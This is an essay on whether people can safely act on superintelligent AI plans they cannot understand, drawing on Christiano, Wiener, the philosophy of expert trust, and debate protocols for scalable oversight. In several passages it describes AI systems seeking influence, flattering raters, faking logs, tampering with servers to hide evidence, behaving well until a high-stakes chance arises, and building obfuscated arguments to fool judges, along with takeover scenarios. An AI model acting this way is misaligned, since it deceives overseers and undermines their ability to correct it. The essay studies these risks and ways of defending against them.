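# Can humans keep checking superintelligent AI plans they cannot understand?

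## The claim and where it came from

In writing on AI risk, superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No system now in use does. Much of the writing about superintelligence concerns what it might do against human wishes, but a related worry is what people would do with its advice. At least in principle, companies, governments and armies act on a plan because somebody in charge can explain why it should work. Some writers expect this to end because a superintelligent AI would produce plans that no human could understand. They expect people to carry out these plans because of their source, and anyone who waits to understand them to lose to rivals who don't. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, who write about the future of AI, have discussed this outcome as human obsolescence.

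The claim joins four assertions, and each of them could be true while the others are false:

- Humans cannot check plans that they do not comprehend.
- They will act on such plans anyway.
- Competition makes it untenable to wait for comprehension.
- The systems on which people rely may not deserve it.

The catastrophe requires all four conditions. If people can catch bad plans without understanding them, then acting on plans they don't understand is about as dangerous as boarding an aeroplane they couldn't have designed. If people refuse to act on plans they can't follow, the worst result is that good plans go unused. Without competitive pressure, a careless government might still wreck its own country, but others could wait and learn from what happened. And if the systems deserve trust, humanity is well served by plans it doesn't understand, which many people would dislike but few would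 call a catastrophe.

This matters to anyone estimating how likely the danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that each assertion has a probability of 0.7 if the ones above it in the list are true. The whole claim then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. The condition is easy to forget, but it matters because the assertions affect one another. Strong competition makes people more likely to act on plans they cannot follow. A long run of good results does too, but it is also some evidence that the system deserves reliance. Multiplying four separate guesses as if the assertions were independent could therefore make the estimate too high or too low.

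### A plan with 40,000 steps

Suppose the operator of a national power grid asks an AI system how to rebuild the grid and gets back a 40,000-step plan. The operator's engineers understand the plan if they can say why it should work, where it could fail, and what would change if its assumptions were false, for instance if winter demand grew twice as fast as expected.

At ten minutes a step, forty engineers could read the whole plan in about a month. Checking combinations of steps is harder, because a step that is harmless on its own may be disastrous in combination with another. The plan's 40,000 steps make roughly 800 million pairs, and far more groups of three or four.

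Checking a plan means using any procedure that makes a bad plan less likely to be approved, whether or not the checker understands the plan. The operator could run the plan through a simulator using the weather of the last fifty winters, pay a rival firm to look for faults, or rebuild one province first. None of these requires knowing why step 17,000 comes before step 17,001. But a check can help and still not be enough. If one plan in ten is bad, and a check passes every good plan and stops a third of the bad ones, about seven in every hundred approved plans are still bad.

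Suppose step 17,000 has crews disconnect a healthy substation for nine weeks, and an engineer asks why. If someone responsible can work out a reason, such as another region needing the transformers, the step was merely unfamiliar. If no responsible human can justify the step except by pointing to the system that recommended it, the step is an opaque instruction. An operator who sends the crews out on that basis is showing deference, which means acting on a recommendation because of its source rather than a judgment of its reasons.

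The operator could approve the plan because the engineers follow the reasons for it. This is the most familiar ground for approval, and it is what comprehension means as defined above.

Another is a certificate, an object such as a formal proof that lets a weak checker confirm a claim it could not have found. The system might attach a proof that no step leaves a hospital without two independent supplies, and a short program could check it line by line. The appeal of such checking is old. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) recalled how seductive he had found it as a student that a machine could attempt a problem and then quickly check the solution. However, a certificate covers only what it states. The hospital proof is about a model of the network, so an operator who relies on it still has to ask whether the model is accurate and whether hospitals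 were the right subject for a proof.

The operator might instead rely on the system's track record, the measured results of its past recommendations. A track record can justify confidence in an outcome even when the operator does not understand the steps. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish: a weaker player can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. But Stockfish has played a great many games under the same rules, while a country rebuilds its power network perhaps once. Good results from 300 village substations are evidence about the national plan only to the extent that the tasks are similar, and judging their similarity requires some of the understanding that the operator lacks. An operator who relies on a track record is deferring to the planner, though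 the deference may be well-founded, whereas an operator who confirms a certificate does not defer on the certified point.

### Wiener's machines and Joy's quotation

In December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture on the difficulty of checking a machine in time. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he disputed the common view that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

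Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that this might take years or even generations. A machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did it, and criticism is useless once the damage is done. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about his body's position. An operator with a working off switch has much the same problem if he does not know when to press it.

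Wiener also saw that some machines could not be judged by their track record. Nelson could be bold at sea because he knew from experience how little practice the continental fleets had. A machine that learned to conduct a "push-button war" would have no comparable record, since collecting one would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change faster than experience could accumulate. Its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, Wiener wrote, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. He therefore advised being quite sure that the purpose put into a fast and irrevocable machine is the one we really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

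Wiener argued both that people may fail to check a machine and that the machine may not deserve obedience. His argument about checking is more modest than the one writers make today. If people are only slow to understand a plan, they can still check it when there is enough time to wait. The stronger claim is that the human mind is too limited to understand some plans, however long people wait. Wiener did not go that far. He thought the brain would keep its advantage over the machine at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep moving upwards.

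Joy, by then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found a passage about permanent dependence in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Readers learn only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted with evident discomfort that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

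Kaczynski described a drift into dependence on machines, not a voluntary surrender of power or a seizure of it by machines. People let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Meanwhile, society grows more complicated, until the decisions that keep it running are too complex for humans to make intelligently. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

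In Kaczynski's account, people defer to machines because deferring gives better results, and they would do so even in a world with a single government and no competing firms. The passage is therefore a useful separate argument for the prediction that people will act on plans they cannot follow, but it is a conjecture without evidence. It also has a gap, because Kaczynski inferred that the machines would be in effective control from the premise that humans could no longer make the decisions. Someone who cannot find a good plan may still be able to recognise a bad one, and the conclusion does not follow wherever a certificate exists.

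Joy's essay introduces competition by citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that in a completely free market superior robots would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Moravec added that markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots' output to support humans in high style, perhaps for a long while. Joy also took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was responding to Kurzweil's scenario of humans merging with robots, not to Kaczynski's passage.

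### Christiano's version

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their makers intend), brought the four assertions together in *What failure looks like* (2019). He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can use trial and error, testing many forms of persuasion and keeping whatever works. That method doesn't work for helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick result to count, so the helper has to understand what they are doing. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

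Christiano's examples are mostly institutions. A police force that optimises for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security may at first prevent crime, and later hide its failures and suppress complaints. For a while people notice and fix the measure. As the system becomes more complex, human reasoning can no longer manage the fixes, and people hand them over to another process of trial and error with another measurable target. Some states may slow down, but Christiano expected them to "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". The competitive part of his argument depends entirely on that prediction, which he stated in half a sentence and supported with no historical case.

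The second half of the essay describes a worse possibility, that training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would do well on every test for as long as doing well gained them influence, so the tests would not weed them out. If people then rely on automated systems to detect the problem, those systems may have the same fault.

*What failure looks like* describes what happens if alignment fails and is not a forecast. Christiano wrote in the comments that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the same exchange, Carl Shulman doubted that a long, slow decline was stable. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would at once use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo the harm already done, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. If Shulman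 is right, there may be less of a middle period in which humanity gets by under plans it cannot follow.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to stop relying on AI even after noticing that something was wrong. They would have no other way to get things done, and the collective system they had built would be powerful enough to stop them. By then, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI, and these AIs would not want the change.

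Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), sets out the sequence most plainly. It starts with a world in which people have deployed AI very widely before anything bad happens. AI systems run warehouses and data centres, write most code, make most trades and handle complicated lawsuits. They are fast and numerous and have seen far more data about each of these domains than any person, so few humans still understand the domains that matter most. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to learn the domain quite well, but that work could be automated too. When an audience member objected at this point, Christiano agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding if there were fewer systems and more human labour went into each.

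If nobody can judge whether an AI system's decisions are well reasoned, the practical way to train it is to do what it recommends and see what happens. Christiano compared this to breeding animals, where the breeder selects for fitness without examining how the animals make their choices. AI systems also end up doing most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because decisions come too quickly for people to follow and, in a conflict, one side may complicate matters on purpose. This works well against a single bad system, which the others can oppose or report, but poorly against a flaw they all share because their makers trained them in the same way.

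### Why training on outcomes rewards appearances

Outcome-based training rewards a system for measured results rather than for reasoning that a human has approved. The system proposes an action, someone carries it out, and instruments record what happens. People, or a program standing in for them, then score the record, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely.

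Let *s(a)* be the state of the world that action *a* brings about, *m(s)* what the instruments record of that state, and *R(m)* the score. Training pushes the system towards actions with a high expected *R(m(s(a)))*, but people care about *V(s(a))*, the real worth of the resulting state. An action can raise the score by improving the state in a way that the instruments pick up, or by changing only what the instruments record. Both kinds of action get the same score if they produce the same records.

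The grid operator might be scored on the minutes of lost supply that meters report. A plan can then score well by preventing failures or by shifting them to districts where the meters are broken. Training can reinforce the second kind of plan even if nobody intended it.

Christiano arranged such cases on a scale. At the mild end, a system flatters the people who rate it. Further along, it writes code that defeats their simple tests, produces false logs, or tampers with a server so that a later investigation finds nothing. Each stage gets around the closer inspection that people introduced in response to the previous one. Punishing the failures that people detect does not reliably prevent this, because a system that gets a low score when caught could learn either not to misbehave or not to misbehave where anyone can find out. Christiano said it was unclear to him which of these training would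 teach. He put the chance of outcomes like these at "tens of percent" and expected that, if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance.

Scoring the reasoning as well as the result would remove some of the incentive, but the overseer must be able to judge the reasoning. Researchers in scalable oversight are trying to solve this problem by developing methods for a weaker overseer to supervise a system that outperforms it.

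Christiano did not regard a world that runs on AI decisions as inherently bad, even if only AI systems understood some things in it. Most people already understand very little of what goes on around them. He said that if he were shown the inside of an Amazon warehouse, he would have no idea what was happening, but he trusts that somebody arranged it towards ends he likes. Even his optimistic futures include a point at which AI systems acting together could take over, but people do not reach it until they have good grounds for confidence that the systems would not try. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the systems are trustworthy and whether people have time to find out.

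Christiano also said in 2023 that he could not tell how far off such a world was, and the newest measurements put present systems well short of superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of fast forecasts, Naam calculates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after his own upward adjustment. At the same success rate, the benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It uses the kind of tasks that Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the models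 were improving at about twice their earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), while the research still advanced mainly through people working with AI assistance.

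## When it is reasonable to act on advice one cannot follow

People often act on advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. A patient takes the tablets a doctor prescribes, and a driver pays for a new part because a mechanic says the old one has failed. If that is reasonable, it may also be reasonable for a grid operator to carry out an AI system's plan without understanding it. Philosophers have worked out conditions under which such deference is rational, and the operator meets some of them.

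### Hardwig on trusting experts

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig wrote that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He thought he might never understand relativity, however long he tried, because he had struggled with first-year calculus and failed to master it.

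Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim, while a layperson has none and could not understand the expert's. The layperson can still have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons, because he can find out that the expert has done the necessary research. Hardwig concluded that the layperson's belief is then rational, and that he would be less rational if he insisted on thinking for himself. On this view, a patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up a little. He may raise an objection, but he has to let the expert judge whether it is a good one.

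B therefore needs to know something about A but very little about the claim. B's reasons add nothing to the case for the claim, so Hardwig held that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Almassi argues in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that the layperson in such a case does have some evidence. This makes little practical difference to the grid operator, whose grounds are only as good as the planner's either way.

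The operator could meet part of Hardwig's standard by establishing that the AI system had analysed far more data about the network than any engineer, which is roughly what B establishes about A. The chain would then end with an AI system, and Hardwig's formula fits only if such a system counts as having the evidence. Even if it does, his account also relies heavily on other human experts.

### When no human expert understands

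Hardwig accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer when the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He observed that these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the arguments themselves and a biased colleague "will be found out". A patient who trusts a cardiologist also relies on the other cardiologists who would notice if she were talking nonsense.

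The clearest difference between trusting a human expert and trusting a system that no human understands is that the system has no human peers who can judge its plans. If an engineer objects when it proposes disconnecting a healthy substation for nine weeks, only that system or another AI system can tell whether the objection is sound.

One reply is that humans already produce work that no single person fully understands. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups measured some 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. The experimenters could not have revised the theory, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having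 the evidence for them, or only the community knows them.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants one person to understand everything. However, each part of the experiment had people who understood it, and the authors met to argue about the analysis. The operator would be in a similar position if each of its forty engineers could vouch for a thousand steps and they could argue about how the steps fitted together. It would no longer be in that position if it reached a step that none of them could justify.

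Another reply is to ask the system for reasons that outsiders can test. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes approving an AI system's work from understanding it. If each person in a chain passes on only an approval, the last has to trust everyone before them, whereas anyone with the relevant knowledge can examine a reason. Lumbroso wants the record of every consequential choice to state what condition would have reversed it.

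Suppose the grid planner's stated reason for disconnecting the substation is that another region needs its transformers. The operator can change the input so that the region has spare transformers and see whether the step disappears from the plan. This doesn't require understanding the other 39,999 steps. The test can expose an invented reason, but a true reason may still be incomplete. Lumbroso claims only that such a test shows whether the record predicts what the system does, not what the system "really" computed.

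### Trusting a process

Scientists have a related problem with computer simulations, which carry out more steps than anyone could check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person does not know everything in the process that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know all of this, given their nature. He thought most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

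*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) explains the definition in terms of access and surveying. Someone may be unable to get all the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or may have them but be unable to check them in the time a human has. The engineers with the grid plan face the second problem, since they have access to every step but cannot survey all the combinations.

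Durán and Formanek argue, against the sceptic, that people can be justified in believing the results of such a process. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example was an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's cup by luck.

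In Goldman's version the believer need not know that the process is reliable. That would be a strange rule for a grid operator, who could be justified by good fortune. Durán and Formanek accordingly require researchers who call a method reliable to give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons depend on further methods, which also have to be reliable, and the two philosophers admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. They describe four sources of support:

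- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the software correctly solves the mathematical model it implements. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness.** Researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result. One team compared two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, starting both from the same conditions.
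- **History.** Past successes and failures show how the method has done so far.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the result is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak support on its own, because an expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic.

Much of this works for the simulator the operator uses to test the plan. People wrote its equations, so engineers can verify that the software solves them and validate the results against past power cuts. The operator could then be justified in believing that the plan would have kept the power on through the last fifty winters, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

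The AI system that wrote the plan is harder to fit into the scheme. If it learned to plan through training, there may be no separate mathematical model of good planning to verify it against. Several AI planners might agree on a plan, but robustness requires models that differ in relevant ways, and Christiano's similarly trained systems would not differ in those ways. Durán and Formanek say that their account can extend beyond simulations if the right methods for establishing reliability are in place. Much of the dispute about superintelligent planners is over whether those methods would be in place.

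Medicine is a familiar case of people preferring results to explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that they were right to work this way. Because medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, he thought confirming a method's accuracy through testing could matter more than explaining how it gets its results. On this view, demanding an explanation from an AI system that has passed rigorous tests could lead to deaths and might give only false comfort.

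London's argument is strong when researchers can run the test. They can give a drug to thousands of similar patients and compare them with thousands who did not get it. They cannot run such a comparison on the country's power grid, because there is only one.

### What a good record leaves open

Suppose the AI system has planned 300 village substations without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, a run this good would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the operator can be fairly confident that the rate for similar jobs is below 1%. But a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 50 failures in a programme of 5,000 substations. The record also provides little evidence about faults that appear only when thousands of substations interact.

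Rebuilding the grid one province at a time would make the AI's track record more relevant at each step. But this takes years, and Wiener's push-button war could not be tested in stages.

A different problem arises if the adviser, like Christiano's influence-seeking systems, has aims of its own. Suppose the operator starts out 90% confident that its planner is competent and honest. It gives a 5% chance to a careless planner that fails one job in twenty, and another 5% to a competent planner that will behave well until it gets a plan important enough to exploit. Assume that the two competent planners never fail at village work. After 300 successes, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

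| Kind of planner | Before | Chance of 300 successes | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Careless | 5% | about 1 in 5 million | almost 0% |
| Competent and waiting | 5% | 100% | 5.3% |

The record has practically ruled out carelessness, but the risk that the planner is dishonest and waiting for a chance to do harm has gone up slightly. Testing it on more village substations would not show whether it is honest, because an honest planner and a waiting one would produce the same results there.

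A clean record is much stronger evidence if a waiting planner sometimes gives itself away. If such a planner misbehaved detectably in one village job in a hundred, 300 clean jobs would reduce the probability that this planner is waiting from 5% to about 0.3%. So the value of the record depends on whether the planner can tell the practice jobs from the one that matters, and a village substation is easy to tell from a national grid.

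People face the same problem with a patient swindler, and Hardwig granted that even careful laypeople are sometimes misled. But laypeople usually know something about a human adviser's interests, such as who pays her and what she would lose if she were caught. An operator who lacks comparable knowledge of an AI system has good reason to believe that it is capable, but much weaker reason to believe that it will use its capability as the operator would like.

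### Raz on following an authority

The operator has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz addressed this practical side of deference in *The Problem of Authority*, where he asked what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another.

His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons themselves. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may not care about water toys, but she wants the club to run well, and the board can better judge how to run it. In Raz's account, the rule then replaces her own weighing of the reasons for and against water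 toys, instead of being one more reason for her to weigh.

Raz added an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better to get the answer right than to decide for oneself. He also required that people be able to know, through reasonable inquiry, that an authority meets both conditions, because otherwise they would be obeying it haphazardly. None of this requires them to understand the individual directives.

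The operator already has reasons to keep the lights on, protect hospitals and spend money sensibly. If the AI plan would serve these better than anything its engineers could design, it satisfies the normal justification thesis, whether or not anybody understands it. But the operator may not be able to know that it does, since the evidence is the record and the simulations discussed above. The independence condition probably holds for choosing cable routes, but it is less likely to hold for choosing which districts lose power first in a shortage, a decision many people would want humans to make. A long plan can contain a decision of this second kind in what looks like a routine switching schedule, and the engineers would need to understand the schedule to find it.

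Placani doubts that people can meet the knowability requirement even with human authorities. She argues that someone who believes the normal justification thesis is satisfied has a reason to act *as if* the authority were legitimate, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. If that belief is false, it may explain or excuse the obedience without justifying it. What counts as complying better with reason can also be too vague to settle. If the new grid has fewer power cuts and higher bills, the operator's customers may not agree that it is an improvement.

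In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that the thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. For example, it would be foolish to ignore a stockbroker who never made mistakes, but she would still have no right to be obeyed. I think this distinction matters to the grid operator. If the plan has authority in Raz's sense, engineers should put aside the doubts it was supposed to settle, but if it is only very good advice, they can follow most of it and still stop at step 17,000.

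### Danaher on good decisions without legitimacy

A state that forces people to comply with its decisions seems to owe them more than good results. Scott Hershovitz argued in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher 2016) applied a similar concern to algorithms. Danaher used "algocracy" to mean a system of government organised around computer algorithms that limit how people can take part in it, not a seizure of power by machines.

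Danaher modelled his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by those who know best. Estlund held that even if some group would make better decisions, the public must be able to understand the reasons for them. Danaher argued that legitimate procedures must let people participate in public decisions and understand them, and that increasing reliance on algorithms limits both. He concluded that algorithms threaten legitimacy even when their decisions are good. He also cared about outcomes, so he thought the loss of legitimacy should be weighed against the benefits.

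Danaher set the standard of comprehension fairly high. Besides knowing that a tax algorithm picks out likely evaders, citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not in every detail. An explanation that only trained specialists can follow does not meet the standard. The grid plan could therefore fail his test even if all forty engineers understood it. The failure would be most serious where the state used the plan to coerce people, for instance by taking a farmer's land for a new line.

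An obvious objection is that citizens already live under decisions whose technical basis they cannot follow. Danaher accepted this but called it a compromise that we should probably overcome if we could, and he feared that algorithms would widen the gap between experts and everyone else. I think this answer is incomplete. If government that relies on human experts is legitimate enough to accept, he needs to say how much wider the gap can become before such government stops being legitimate.

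Danaher did not recommend abandoning the algorithms, which can find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss and might be less biased than officials. He considered several ways of keeping people involved, including human review and personal AI assistants, and doubted that any would be enough alone, although some combination might be. Reviewers cannot assess a system that no human can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, the public has to defer to them. A citizen with an AI assistant has to defer to the assistant and to whoever built it.

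In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity removes legitimacy when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public, but not by itself. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need some other ground for calling their rule illegitimate.

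That reply would matter most if an AI system governed by itself. But in the grid case, a minister would still approve the plan and send officials to take the land. The farmer could reasonably ask the minister why the line had to cross that field, and the minister could say only that the system recommended it.

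## What mathematics says about checking work one could not do

The minister would have a better answer for the farmer if the engineers could confirm that the plan was sound, even though they could never have written it. Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem for decades and proved that a weak checker can sometimes confirm far more than it could work out alone. However, a national grid plan meets only some of the conditions their proofs require.

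### Puzzles and certificates

Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates, but is trivial to check once completed. In a more extreme example from Cook (2024), *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, someone given the product of two 1,000-digit primes has practically no chance of finding the primes but could check a proposed pair in a split second.

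Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some NP problems lie outside P, which would make them much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

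NP guarantees a certificate only for the answer "yes". Suppose the operator asks whether any sequence of equipment failures could black out a hospital under the new plan. If one could, engineers given that sequence can run it through the simulator. If none could, the engineers may have to rule out every sequence, because a shorter proof may not exist. Operators usually want to confirm that no such sequence exists.

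### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker who can ask questions can do better than one who only reads a certificate. Imagine a colour-blind buyer whose supplier claims that two balls have different colours. The buyer holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the supplier always knows. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the buyer strong evidence that the colours differ, even though he still cannot see the difference.

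Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. A strong prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. The procedure must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning any prover has at most a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

Around 1990, researchers proved that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. However, the proof works by translating the whole computation into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that when one step is asking a person whether an outcome is acceptable. Debate is one way to check computations that include such steps.

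### A debate over a ledger

Suppose a ledger has 1,048,576 entries that add up to £50,000,000, and an AI system called Alice claims that the total is £50,000,300. A second system, Bob, says she is wrong. A judge has no time to add a million numbers, so he asks Alice for the total of each half and checks only that her two figures add up to £50,000,300. If they do, at least one must be false, and he asks Bob which. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way.

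Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, one entry remains after 20 halvings, so the judge only has to do 20 additions and look up that entry. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true figures at every stage, and the last entry would have matched whichever halves Bob chose. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict without knowing beforehand which of them is honest.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the same procedure for counting prime numbers. It proves that for any question in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer after a debate of polynomial length if both debaters play optimally. Without help, such a judge can answer only questions in P, and with a single adviser who supplies certificates, the judge can answer those in NP. Debate extends the range further because the debaters can raise objections, reply to them, and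 so on.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that one wins exactly when the other loses, and that the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their hope for real debates depended on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they regarded as an empirical question. Researchers have since begun to test this in trials with human judges.

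Human time is limited, so it also matters how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read very little. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge inspects only that one. For a computation with *s* operations, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 43 bits for about a trillion operations. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, and in this example Alice has to write down about a trillion results for Bob to search.

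### Inspecting steps at random

The operator could have its engineers inspect a random sample of steps instead of using debaters. If a share *p* of the steps is bad and the engineers draw *n* steps independently, the chance that they see at least one bad step is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of steps that are bad | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
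| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | about 300,000 |

Sampling is therefore good for catching careless work, in which mistakes are common, but poor for catching sabotage, for which one mistake may be enough. If exactly one of the plan's 40,000 steps is fatal, a sample of 300 different steps includes it less than 1% of the time. If the danger comes from two steps that are harmless separately, the sample includes both about once in 18,000 attempts. Even when the sample includes the bad step, the engineers still have to recognise it.

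Suppose Alice's false total came from a single altered entry in the ledger. A judge who read 21 entries at random would find it about once in 50,000 attempts. The debate leads him to it every time with roughly the same amount of work, because Bob knows where to look.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. An honest opponent may then know that the argument is wrong without knowing where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

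In one example, Alice and Bob debate whether a very large number is prime. It is the product of two unknown primes, and a quick test tells both debaters that it is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. He guesses a range, and Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. They repeat this until they reach a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor, so Alice wins.

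The judge cannot solve this by ruling for Bob whenever he insists there must be an error somewhere. If the number were prime, Alice could truthfully make the same ten claims, and a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint. In this example the judge could run the quick test himself, but most arguments have no such test.

Alice could instead write out her whole argument in steps that a person can judge. The 2024 paper *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* takes roughly this approach, which lets an honest debater win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written out for humans may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system could follow is short.

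In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides her argument into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They continue until they reach a question a human can judge directly. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins.

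In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each is equally likely to contain it. He then rejects Alice's conclusion while giving each of her subclaims a 90% chance of being true. Alice is rewarded only for finding a wrong estimate, in proportion to Bob's error. She does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by only a tenth. If she divides that range into ten again, he is off by at most a hundredth.

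The theorem about this protocol requires a measure of how fragile an argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4. For an argument with *d* levels, they proved two things:

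- **Completeness.** If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob.
- **Soundness.** Against any Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward below her share of correct answers divided by ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small margin. He needs more computation than she does, but not vastly more as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts.

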